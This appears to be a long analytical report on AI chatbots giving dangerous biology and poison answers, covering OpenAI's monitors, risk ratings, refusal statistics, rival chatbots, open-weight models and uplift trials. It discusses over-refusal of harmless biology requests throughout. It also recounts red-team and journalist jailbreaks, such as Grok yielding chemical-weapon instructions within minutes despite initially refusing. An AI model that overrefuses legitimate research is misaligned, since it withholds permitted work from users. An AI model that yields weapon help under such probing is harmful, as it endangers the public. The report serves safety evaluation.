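OpenAI also scans conversations to find users who break its rules. Automated systems flag suspicious accounts, and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, help decide whether to ban them. Reviewers can consider a user's whole history, which may reveal a purpose that no single message does. OpenAI tries to stop banned users from returning with new accounts.

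The system cards describe one test of this process. OpenAI sent two days of its testers' conversations through the ordinary review system. Every tester active in those two days ended up in the queue for high-risk cases, and staff banned them all. But the testers attacked the product persistently, which made them easier to spot than someone who asks two dangerous questions among months of harmless ones. OpenAI gave no figures for how long the bans took or how many ordinary users its reviewers wrongly banned.

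If OpenAI bans a user who has already received a dangerous answer, detection worked but prevention failed. The model did not refuse, and the monitor either missed the answer or did not check it. If the model refused and OpenAI then banned the user, both worked. The Journal's report apparently included both kinds of case, since only some of the users got detailed answers.

OpenAI claims in its system cards that if a dangerous answer gets through, the company will detect the misuse and respond before it causes severe harm. This is plausible for someone trying to make a virus, because they would lose the model's help with all the later steps. But someone who wanted a poison might already have everything they needed. Teran praised the design but called the speed of detection and intervention perhaps the most critical open question.

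### Vetted access for researchers

Strict limits for the public are easier to defend if scientists have another way to get help. In 2025 OpenAI was setting up a programme for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences. These customers would get detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models would still refuse to help with weapons.

This safeguard lets OpenAI be stricter with other users without stopping important research, though it doesn't itself catch anyone. OpenAI's June 2026 biodefence plan lists the kinds of organisation that could be given access, including national laboratories, university groups, companies and nonprofits. OpenAI would monitor their use and could narrow or withdraw their access. The plan also rules out help with dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious.

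Vetting an organisation can't guarantee the honesty of everyone who works there, and someone could steal an approved user's account. Many legitimate users, including students and scientists without institutional backing, will never qualify. In its 2025 system cards, OpenAI called the risk from the programme minimal because the conditions were strict, but it had not yet opened the programme. The system cards report no measure of the programme's performance, such as how many applicants OpenAI turned down or whether any approved user misused their access.

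### What changed by autumn 2026

By the time the Journal published its report, OpenAI had added a safeguard that can stop a dangerous answer while the model is still writing it. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal calculations for patterns that tend to come before harmful text. When they find one, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the reply or lets it continue. Sol and Terra, the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, have these classifiers, but Luna, the cheapest, does not.

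The older two-stage monitor now checks for chemical as well as biological dangers, and OpenAI gives work with toxins as an example of what it restricts. On difficult biology examples, the whole monitoring system had a recall of 94.8 per cent. This isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figure of 83.8 per cent, which was for the reasoning monitor alone and came from a different test. OpenAI did not report precision this time, so it's impossible to tell how many harmless conversations the system flagged.

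OpenAI can also take milder steps than a ban, such as watching an account more closely, tightening its blocking, suggesting that the user apply for vetted access, or cutting off only the most advanced biological help. False positives then do less harm, because a wrongly flagged researcher need not lose the whole account.

The models themselves changed in both directions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, continues a series of biology tests that OpenAI runs without the monitors:

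| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests not over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused about three in ten harmless requests. OpenAI almost eliminated this over-refusal over the next two versions, but safety fell slightly with each one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released 16 days before the Journal's report, failed on 5.7 per cent of severe requests, up from 4.2 per cent for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra then cut that to 0.2 per cent while refusing only slightly more harmless requests. Better training can reduce the trade-off developers face between safety and over-refusal.

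GPT-6 Astra also resists manipulation much better. OpenAI tested it on prompts that other AI models had written to get past earlier versions' refusals. In the severe biology category, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3 per cent of these prompts and GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the prompts were designed to beat the older models. But half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train GPT-6 Astra, so the new model had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's methods.

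The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found that the model refused only 66 per cent of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent. SecureBio later tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the model refused 82.9 per cent of the prompts that SecureBio thought it should, but that the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99 to 95.3 per cent. SecureBio and OpenAI may draw the line between acceptable and dangerous answers in different places, and SecureBio has noted that the answers its test counts as failures vary in risk. Even so, GPT-6 Astra gave substantive answers to about one in six of the prompts that SecureBio thought it should refuse, with safeguards that OpenAI considered sufficient for public release.

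OpenAI has also extended the safeguards to more of ChatGPT. In August 2026, it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. It treats both as High in biology and gives them the safeguards described in the GPT-5.6 system card.

Anthropic began with stricter limits and then relaxed them. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and restricted access to Claude Mythos 5. When Fable's safeguards flag a biology question, the system passes it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. At launch Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes caught harmless requests. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of biology questions that triggered the switch was "sometimes comically" broad.

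Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In August Anthropic adjusted the biology safeguards, and switches to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent in its tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It kept separate public and restricted versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two forms, with extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards on the public one.

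Cutting flags by 85 per cent may not make a chatbot more dangerous. In the example of a million conversations, all but about ten of the 10,000 flags were false, so a developer could in principle remove 8,500 flags without missing a dangerous conversation. But if the ten dangerous conversations looked much like the harmless ones, the same cut could let most of the ten through.

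## Did OpenAI lower GPT-5's risk rating?

The Journal reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025. OpenAI applies its full set of biology safeguards to models rated High, so a lower rating could have weakened the protection against dangerous answers. The system cards for GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.1, do not confirm the change, and in November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was still treating GPT-5.1 as High.

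### What the ratings mean

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. Under the old version, OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below. Fortune (2025) reported that the company may now release a High model with adequate safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk and now asks only whether a model reaches High or the level above it, Critical. A model downgraded from High would therefore have no special rating.

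*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the fuller definition of High for biology and chemistry, which requires a model to give novices "counterfactual" help, meaning help they would not otherwise have had. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, the year before it launched ChatGPT, so it can't excuse a model on the grounds that other chatbots already give the same help. The post criticises the definition for leaving open whether the model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If one novice in 10,000 succeeded, OpenAI could defend rating the model High or below High.

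A High rating requires OpenAI to protect the model from theft and put safeguards against misuse in place before release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended the rating for GPT-5, then decided, based on a confidential report, that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. The rating also affected businesses that build products on GPT-5. If OpenAI saw repeated dangerous requests from such a product, it could ask the business to give each user an identifying code, and could cut off a business that declined.

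OpenAI has promised to halt development if a model is rated Critical. The framework doesn't require the special biology safeguards for models rated below High, although OpenAI can choose to keep them, and its general rules against harmful help still apply.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-5 High

OpenAI gave the High rating to GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as a precaution. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but described it as "on the cusp" of that ability. Its main reason for the rating was to prepare for later updates that might be more capable. The Decoder, summarising the Journal's report, was less cautious, writing that OpenAI had flagged the model internally because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards.

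The rating also covered the "pro" setting, which uses extra computing power to run the same model. OpenAI applied the High safeguards to gpt-5-thinking-mini as well, but did not list the fast gpt-5-main or the very small gpt-5-thinking-nano among the models with those safeguards.

To estimate what a model could do if its refusals failed, OpenAI sometimes tests a "helpful-only" version, which it trains not to refuse. Four of its five biology tests for GPT-5 compared models with human experts:

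| Test | Task | Expert scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Find faults in laboratory work with viruses, using text and images | 22.1% (median) | All models scored higher |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | Correct errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | All models scored lower than both |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions that usually require hands-on experience or contacts in the field | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | All models scored between the two |
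| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | Correct errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | GPT-5 came first, one percentage point above o3 |

The fifth test used long written questions about how someone would create a biological threat. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous biological agents in national security work. An older AI model marked the answers, after OpenAI had checked its marking against a biosecurity expert's. OpenAI concluded that the helpful-only version of GPT-5 seemed able to combine relevant information on every stage of the process.

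SecureBio ran its own tests, each ten times, and compared the averages with the scores of human experts who answered questions chosen to suit their specialities:

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 reasoning model | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |

GPT-5 easily beat the experts but did not beat o3, an older model that OpenAI had not rated High. SecureBio found that GPT-5 did not beat o3 on longer tasks either. On a genetic design task, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 scored 0.825 and the helpful-only version of o3 scored 0.830. On a laboratory automation task, GPT-5 scored 0.15, while o3 and the human experts both scored 0.22. The ordinary version of GPT-5, which has safeguards, refused every prompt in these longer tasks.

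These scores alone do not explain why OpenAI gave GPT-5 a higher rating than o3. A reviewer who reexamined them in the autumn could equally have argued that GPT-5's rating was too high or that o3's had been too low. OpenAI also warned that its tests set a lower bound on the models' abilities, because better prompting or further training might reveal more.

The results are even less informative about poisons, the subject of most of the queries. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it concentrated on biological tests and used them as indicators for the whole category. But a model's skill at troubleshooting a virology experiment is a poor measure of how much it could help a poisoner.

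OpenAI also had to show that the safeguards worked. Testers on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, made 28,367 attempts to get forbidden biological answers from the reasoning model. They submitted 277 high-quality reports of success, a rate of about 1 per cent. OpenAI examined 60 examples and concluded that its monitor would have blocked 58 of them. It attributed the other two to mistakes in grading.

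### The claimed downgrade

According to The Decoder, the Journal reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic responses since the model's release. The Decoder's summary does not specify the new rating, the version of GPT-5, or whether any safeguards changed. Pearl does not mention the downgrade, and OpenAI's reply, as he describes it, did not address the rating. The downgrade is therefore less well supported than the existence of the queries, which OpenAI effectively acknowledged.

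The best evidence against a general downgrade is OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published on 12 November. OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology and chemistry, as it had treated GPT-5 at launch, and that it was keeping the corresponding safeguards. If OpenAI had decided that autumn that its reasoning models no longer needed the rating, it would have had little reason to give it to GPT-5.1. The statement doesn't rule out a change to GPT-5's own rating, because it covers that rating only "at launch".

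The original GPT-5 system card doesn't record a downgrade either. OpenAI added a section on another subject in April 2026 and marked the date, but left the High rating in place. This is weak evidence, because a system card mainly describes a model at release and OpenAI might not use it to announce a later decision.

The system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a later fast model, calls it "the first Instant model" that OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. This seems to conflict with the November document, which covered both GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking and gave the High rating to "GPT-5.1" without distinguishing between them. OpenAI may have meant only the Thinking model in November. It is also possible that GPT-5.1 Instant was High in biology but not in cybersecurity, and that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first to be High in both.

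These documents contain no information on whether OpenAI changed GPT-5's own rating after launch. They do contradict the broader claim that OpenAI had stopped treating its main reasoning models as High by mid-November.

### What the Journal's sources may have meant

An internal reassessment best fits both the Journal's report and the system cards. OpenAI wrote that it had decided to "treat" GPT-5 as High, which is different from concluding that the model had reached the threshold. Staff might have decided in the autumn that the model fell short, while the company continued to treat it publicly as High. An employee could accurately describe that to a reporter as a lowered rating. In that case, the safeguards may not have changed.

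The downgrade might instead have concerned another version of GPT-5. OpenAI was updating the fast model in this period, and its November document compares versions from 15 August and 3 October. But the fast model had no public High rating, so if OpenAI lowered its rating, that rating must have been internal. The downgrade could also have concerned gpt-5-thinking-mini, which had the High safeguards at launch. A downgrade of another version would be the more worrying explanation if OpenAI removed safeguards from a widely used model.

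OpenAI could also have changed the threshold. The definition of High is vague enough that OpenAI could have interpreted it more strictly without rewording it. Fortune reported that critics had singled out the framework's clause on what OpenAI may do if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But that clause concerns the safeguards OpenAI requires, and a source might have confused a change in those with a change in the rating. Neither The Decoder nor Pearl mentions a new threshold or a rival's release, so this explanation has the least support.

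OpenAI might also have lowered the rating and restored it before 12 November, but its use of the word "continuing" makes that less likely. The Decoder's one-sentence account may also have simplified a more complicated passage in the Journal.

The employees' discoveries would not prove that a lower rating was wrong. The rating concerns what a model could do without its safeguards, whereas a problematic answer to a user shows that the safeguards failed. An answer might break OpenAI's rules and still contain nothing that isn't in a textbook. The discoveries would matter for the rating if the answers revealed an ability that OpenAI's tests had missed. Either way, they would be a strong reason not to relax the safeguards.

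To lower GPT-5's precautionary rating, OpenAI should have needed new evidence that the model was safer than it had feared. A lack of proof that the model was dangerous would not have been enough, because the point of a precaution is to act before the evidence is complete. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for doing that with ChatGPT agent. There is still a reasonable argument for being willing to lower such a rating. OpenAI gave it to GPT-5 without definitive evidence, and if later tests had shown that novices gained little, keeping it would have restricted legitimate users for no benefit.

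OpenAI can publish a judgement about risk quickly. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, the day after the company reached that conclusion. OpenAI could settle the dispute over GPT-5 with a similar post stating which model it reassessed, when, and on what evidence.

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, saying that its research leaders for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides agree that separate senior staff are responsible for biological and cyber risks, but disagree about whether that means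 the team no longer exists. The change came too late to explain what happened in autumn 2025.

### The instruction about refusals

According to The Decoder, the Journal also reported that executives told staff the models shouldn't say "no" too often, because that could block health researchers. The Decoder's summary does not name the executives, date the instruction or quote it in full. The executives may have set a target for refusals or only expressed a general concern.

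The concern about excessive refusals was reasonable. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described its biology policy as conservative and thought the model was more likely to refuse harmless queries than to reveal dangerous information. It also named health as one of ChatGPT's three most common uses. Refusals in biology can delay useful work. OpenAI has written that its models help scientists identify drugs likely to succeed in human trials and could soon help design better vaccines. It also expects them to help experts detect emerging biological threats earlier, so a model that refuses too readily could hinder people who defend against outbreaks.

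Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more dangerous answers. Staff could have followed the executives' instruction by using safe-completion, so that the models gave general explanations instead of refusing but revealed nothing that OpenAI's rules forbade.

A general explanation often isn't enough for a researcher. Someone whose experiment has failed needs practical detail, which OpenAI trained GPT-5 to withhold from the public on dual-use subjects. The need to satisfy researchers therefore puts pressure on OpenAI to relax that limit for everyone. The planned programme for vetted scientists was a safer way to meet the same need, but it was not yet open when OpenAI released GPT-5.

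An unnecessary refusal also does much less harm than a dangerous answer. A researcher who is refused can rephrase the question, ask a colleague or look up the answer, whereas a dangerous answer could contribute to someone's death. And the needs of health research don't justify helping a user who has spoken of harming family members. OpenAI also wants to sell its products to biologists, which gives executives another reason to want fewer refusals, even if their concern for medicine is sincere.

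An instruction to refuse less is much easier to defend if it comes with a firm limit on dangerous answers, and GPT-6 Astra's results show that the two can be combined. The Decoder does not mention whether the executives set such a limit or whether their instruction changed any model's behavior, so there is no good basis for blaming the instruction for the answers in the Journal's report.

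## Do other companies' chatbots give such answers?

Chatbots from Google, Anthropic, xAI and other companies have also given dangerous answers. Most of the public evidence comes from experts, researchers and journalists who were testing the chatbots, so it doesn't show how often ordinary users get such answers.

Much of the evidence comes from three investigations from early 2026. In January, Henrys's *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons* described how journalists at LBC, a British radio station, had questioned xAI's chatbot Grok. In March, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, and the broadcaster CNN published tests in which researchers posed as boys planning violence. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) summarises the results. In April, Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reported in the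 *New York Times* on chatbot conversations scientists had shared with the newspaper.

| Investigation | Who asked | Chatbots | Exchanges | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC, January 2026 | Journalists | Grok, then ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude for comparison | Not given | Specialists in chemical weapons |
| CCDH and CNN, March 2026 | Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys | Ten, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | More than 700 responses | CCDH |
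| *New York Times*, April 2026 | Biosecurity experts | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and an unnamed product | More than a dozen conversations | The experts who asked, and seven others |

### What the investigators found

The *Times* investigation is closest in subject to the *Journal*'s. One of the scientists who gave the newspaper transcripts was Kevin Esvelt, who works on genetic engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In his exchanges, ChatGPT discussed how to spread biological material, Gemini compared diseases of farm animals, and Claude proposed a new toxin. Another scientist, who stayed anonymous, asked Google's Deep Research tool how to make a virus and received about 8,000 words of instructions. He found errors in them but thought they could still have helped someone with bad intentions.

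An AI developer hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release, and the chatbot gave him a plan for an attack. Relman told the *Times* that the developer then added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the product, so the account is hard to attribute to any company.

The *Times* showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, some of whom thought the advice could help a skilled biologist more than a beginner. The experts who supplied the transcripts chose which ones to share, so the collection is not a representative sample of what the chatbots write. It may also leave out the worst answers, because Esvelt considered some of his conversations too dangerous to publish.

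Some answers are also hard to classify. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly warned Esvelt about the risks and declined to help, then carried out a closely related analysis. A researcher who counted only the refusal would score the conversation as a success.

Smaller services attract less attention from testers. In *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, Alexe (2026) asked DeepAI, which receives more than 15 million visits a month, about a virus. She checked the answer against the scientific literature and found it broadly accurate, though it did not contain a complete procedure. She published only one conversation.

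Henrys reports that Grok gave LBC's journalists instructions for making several chemical weapons, including a toxin, and information about a biological weapon. Grok at first said it could not give some details, but the journalists still got what they wanted in less than five minutes. Specialists told LBC that some of the guidance could cause serious harm, including to the person following it. They also stressed that the information does not give someone the skill or intention to use it.

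LBC also tried ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which would not give usable details, and Claude, which ended the conversation, according to its article *Top terror expert warns 'we can't underestimate' impact of AI on terrorism*. The comparison suggests that Grok was unusually permissive that January, but LBC did not report how many times its journalists tried each chatbot or whether they used the same questions.

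Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, told LBC that Grok's instructions ruled out help only when a user clearly intended to build a weapon, whereas Claude's ruled out any information that could be used to create one. If he is right, a user could have avoided Grok's rule by not revealing their intent. OpenAI designed safe-completion to avoid this weakness by judging the answer rather than the user's intent.

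CCDH and CNN tested almost the opposite situation, in which the user strongly hints at a violent purpose. Their researchers ran 18 scenarios between November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. These included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and bombings, but the coverage mentions none about poisons or biological weapons. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* counts more than 700 responses, or roughly 70 per chatbot if the researchers divided them evenly.

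On average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged the user in 12 per cent of cases. Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that ChatGPT helped 61 per cent of the time. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97 per cent, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Each of those two gave about 70 responses, so they differ by only a couple of answers. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

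Much of the help in these tests was ordinary information, such as a map or a shop's location, which was dangerous only because of what the user had already written. The tests therefore measure whether a chatbot connects a request with the rest of the conversation. That skill would matter for the user in the Journal's report who spoke of harming family members, but it has little to do with how much a chatbot will disclose about biology to someone who hints at no motive.

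### What the companies replied

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all told the *Times* that the conversations were not detailed enough to let someone cause harm. According to The Star, which republished the article, Google said its biologists had reviewed Esvelt's Gemini conversations and found only harmless, publicly available information. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished plausible text from what someone would need to act. She said Anthropic set strict limits on biology and accepted that this meant refusing some harmless requests.

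Outsiders can't easily check these replies because the *Times* withheld the details needed to do so. The companies were judging their own products, but the *Times* also has a conflict of interest, which it disclosed, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Google also argued that its models had changed. It told the *Times* that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the one about making a virus. It made a similar point about the CCDH tests, which had used a model that no longer ran Gemini. The *Star* quotes Google as saying its current model handled "the vast majority" of the prompts appropriately, while the *Irish Examiner*'s version of the quote has "some". Google based this claim on an internal review, which is weaker evidence than a repeat of the tests by CCDH would be.

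Anthropic had tightened Claude's limits on one threat to crops. When the *Times* asked about that threat, the current model refused to answer, but an earlier version that Anthropic still offered answered in detail. Sanderford said this was deliberate, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

OpenAI called CCDH's methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its safeguards, but the coverage does not include OpenAI's specific objections. Meta said it had fixed the problem and had contacted law enforcement more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks. Meta also runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and the Irish Examiner does not report how many of those referrals, if any, came from chatbot conversations.

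xAI replied to LBC with an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies." The British government called the findings "deeply concerning" and said that it had raised them with the company. In a later account of its safeguards, xAI writes that Grok 4.6 often looks for mismatches between a user's stated purpose and the contents of a task, and refuses when it finds them. That would address the weakness Hall described, but it is the company's own description of a different version.

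### The same questions for every model

A fairer comparison would give every model the same questions. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) did this for SecureBio in *BioTIER*, which tested 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, of which 398 asked for information that models should withhold from the public and 144 were harmless. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each model, which comes to more than 280,000 responses.

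Three other AI models marked most of the answers by majority vote. They counted an answer as a failure if it contained the substance of what the prompt asked for, even with warnings. They counted a general explanation in place of the dangerous detail as a refusal, so the scoring did not penalise safe-completion. The markers did not assess whether the information was correct or usable.

Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5, the model at the centre of the Journal's report, refused 73.4 per cent. The researchers tested four leading models again on 2 July 2026, only weeks after the first round:

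| Model | Developer | Refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Between May and July, Gemini rose from last of the four to second, though its name stayed the same. Google had evidently added a filter around the model, since almost all of Gemini's refusals in July came from the surrounding system, compared with none in May. Gemini's answers to harmless prompts barely changed. Grok and GPT-5.5 became more permissive, and the researchers do not establish why.

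Anthropic's strictness also affected harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent of them, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was less strict and refused only 41.1 per cent of the dangerous prompts.

These results differ from those of the news investigations but don't contradict them. Grok came second of the four in May, although it had been the only one of LBC's four chatbots to fail in January. LBC asked mostly about chemical weapons and probably tested an earlier Grok model. Claude had the best refusal rates but gave Esvelt information about a toxin. Even a chatbot that refuses 95 per cent of dangerous questions answers one in 20.

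### Why the results can't be ranked against the Journal's report

A published transcript shows that a chatbot gave an answer once, but not how many times it refused. One frightening transcript could come from a very strict model or a very permissive one.

The people asking were different too. An expert is more likely than a novice to get a detailed answer, because an expert knows the right terms, notices when an answer is vague and can ask for the missing part. But the Journal's users were numerous and had months to ask, so some may have found weaknesses that a few scientists missed. A developer could measure from its records whether experts or ordinary users get more dangerous answers, but the public can't.

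The sources rarely cover the same model versions. The queries in the Journal's report began in summer 2025 and apparently continued into 2026, while CCDH ran its tests in late 2025 and LBC published in January. Three of the four models in the table changed so much within weeks that even two tests of the same named model may reflect different safeguards.

*BioTIER* comes closest to ranking the models, but only on its own prompts. Marshall and colleagues asked single questions, only in English, without the follow-ups that a real conversation would include. They also reached the models through developer interfaces, so the results may differ from those in the ChatGPT app. Their prompts concern biology, including toxins, whereas most of the queries in the Journal's report concerned poisons. The Journal's report also has no refusal rate to compare with theirs.

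The outside investigations by LBC, the CCDH and the *Times* covered only the investigators' own exchanges with chatbots or those that experts shared with them. No public investigation has looked at what ordinary users ask Gemini, Claude or Grok, so none can show whether OpenAI's record is better or worse than its rivals'.

### Open-weight models

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on computers that their developers control or rent, and every question passes through systems the developers can monitor. But anyone can download an open-weight model's files, run them on their own machine and alter them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that China has embraced such models. American companies, including OpenAI, have also released some.

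A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse, but someone who has the files can retrain it to remove the refusals. If a person runs the model privately, no company can read the conversations, ban the user or refer the case to the police. Alexe points out that private use also hides the early research for an attack, which investigators might otherwise notice. The developer can't recall downloaded copies to fix a weakness it discovers later.

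The Journal could report on hundreds of ChatGPT users because OpenAI could see what they had typed. If hundreds of people had asked the same things of open-weight models on their own computers, nobody would have a record of it. A lack of similar reports about open-weight models is therefore no evidence that people use them more safely.

These limits don't apply to every use of an open-weight model. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but the company also runs its own chatbot, whose conversations it can monitor. The largest models need far more memory than a home computer has, so many people use copies run by a hosting company, which could apply its own safeguards. Most users have no reason to alter a model, so the developer's trained refusals still work for them.

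Those refusals were weak in mid-2026. The best open-weight model in the *BioTIER* tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1 per cent of the dangerous prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones in capability, and argues that strict safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while permissive alternatives are free to download. If that gap held for biology, open-weight models would have matched GPT-5 by about the end of 2025, about seven months before the Journal published its report.

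SecureBio's argument is strongest for a determined and technically able attacker. It is weaker for someone who acts on impulse and uses whichever chatbot is already on their phone, because ChatGPT's safeguards can still stop that person or at least give OpenAI a chance to notice them.

Newer open-weight models may refuse more. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Those averages cover several kinds of harm, so they can't be compared directly with the *BioTIER* results, which concern only biology. They also describe the model as released, and anyone who downloads Beam can change how it behaves.

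Leaving the most dangerous material out of the training text would be harder to undo, because the model would have no hidden knowledge for a user to unlock. Marshall and colleagues recommend this for the narrowest and most dangerous of their categories. Someone could still train the missing knowledge back in, but they would first have to recognise what was missing and find the right documents.

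## How much do such answers help someone cause harm?

Keeping dangerous material out of a model's training text is worthwhile only if the model's answers let people do harm they otherwise couldn't. This extra ability is called uplift. The experts who called some of ChatGPT's answers "deadly accurate" were judging the text, not how much uplift it gave. An accurate answer gives no uplift to someone who would have found the same information in a library, and very little to someone who can't put it into practice.

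### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers usually measure how much AI models help people by running randomized trials, as in medicine. They randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the other can use only the internet. If the first group does better by more than chance would explain, the difference is called uplift.

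The same result can sound large or small depending on how researchers express it. If 2 people in 100 succeed without a model and 4 in 100 succeed with one, the model has doubled the success rate, but only 2 more people in 100 succeed.

The measured uplift also depends on what a model is compared with. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021, whereas most trials compare it with today's internet with AI tools blocked. Neither comparison shows what ChatGPT adds for someone who could download a permissive open-weight model instead. ChatGPT might add almost nothing for that person, even if AI as a whole had helped a great deal.

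*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon, shows how far accuracy and uplift can diverge. The researchers asked 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science to plan fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used a search engine, another used an unreleased AI model, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help on a second day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

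Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement over a search engine as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological plans showed the least effect of the four kinds. The chemical plans improved in some practical respects, but their science was not measurably better, even though the experts rated 69 per cent of the chemical conversations as equal to instruction from an experienced teacher with a doctorate. They gave the same rating to 19 per cent of the biological conversations.

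Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are the experts' predictions of what would have worked. Because the definition of "material" was strict, a smaller but real benefit would have counted as no benefit.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The best evidence about practical work comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research group Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, four-fifths of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone with harmless materials on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them safety rules and how to use AI models, but no biology.

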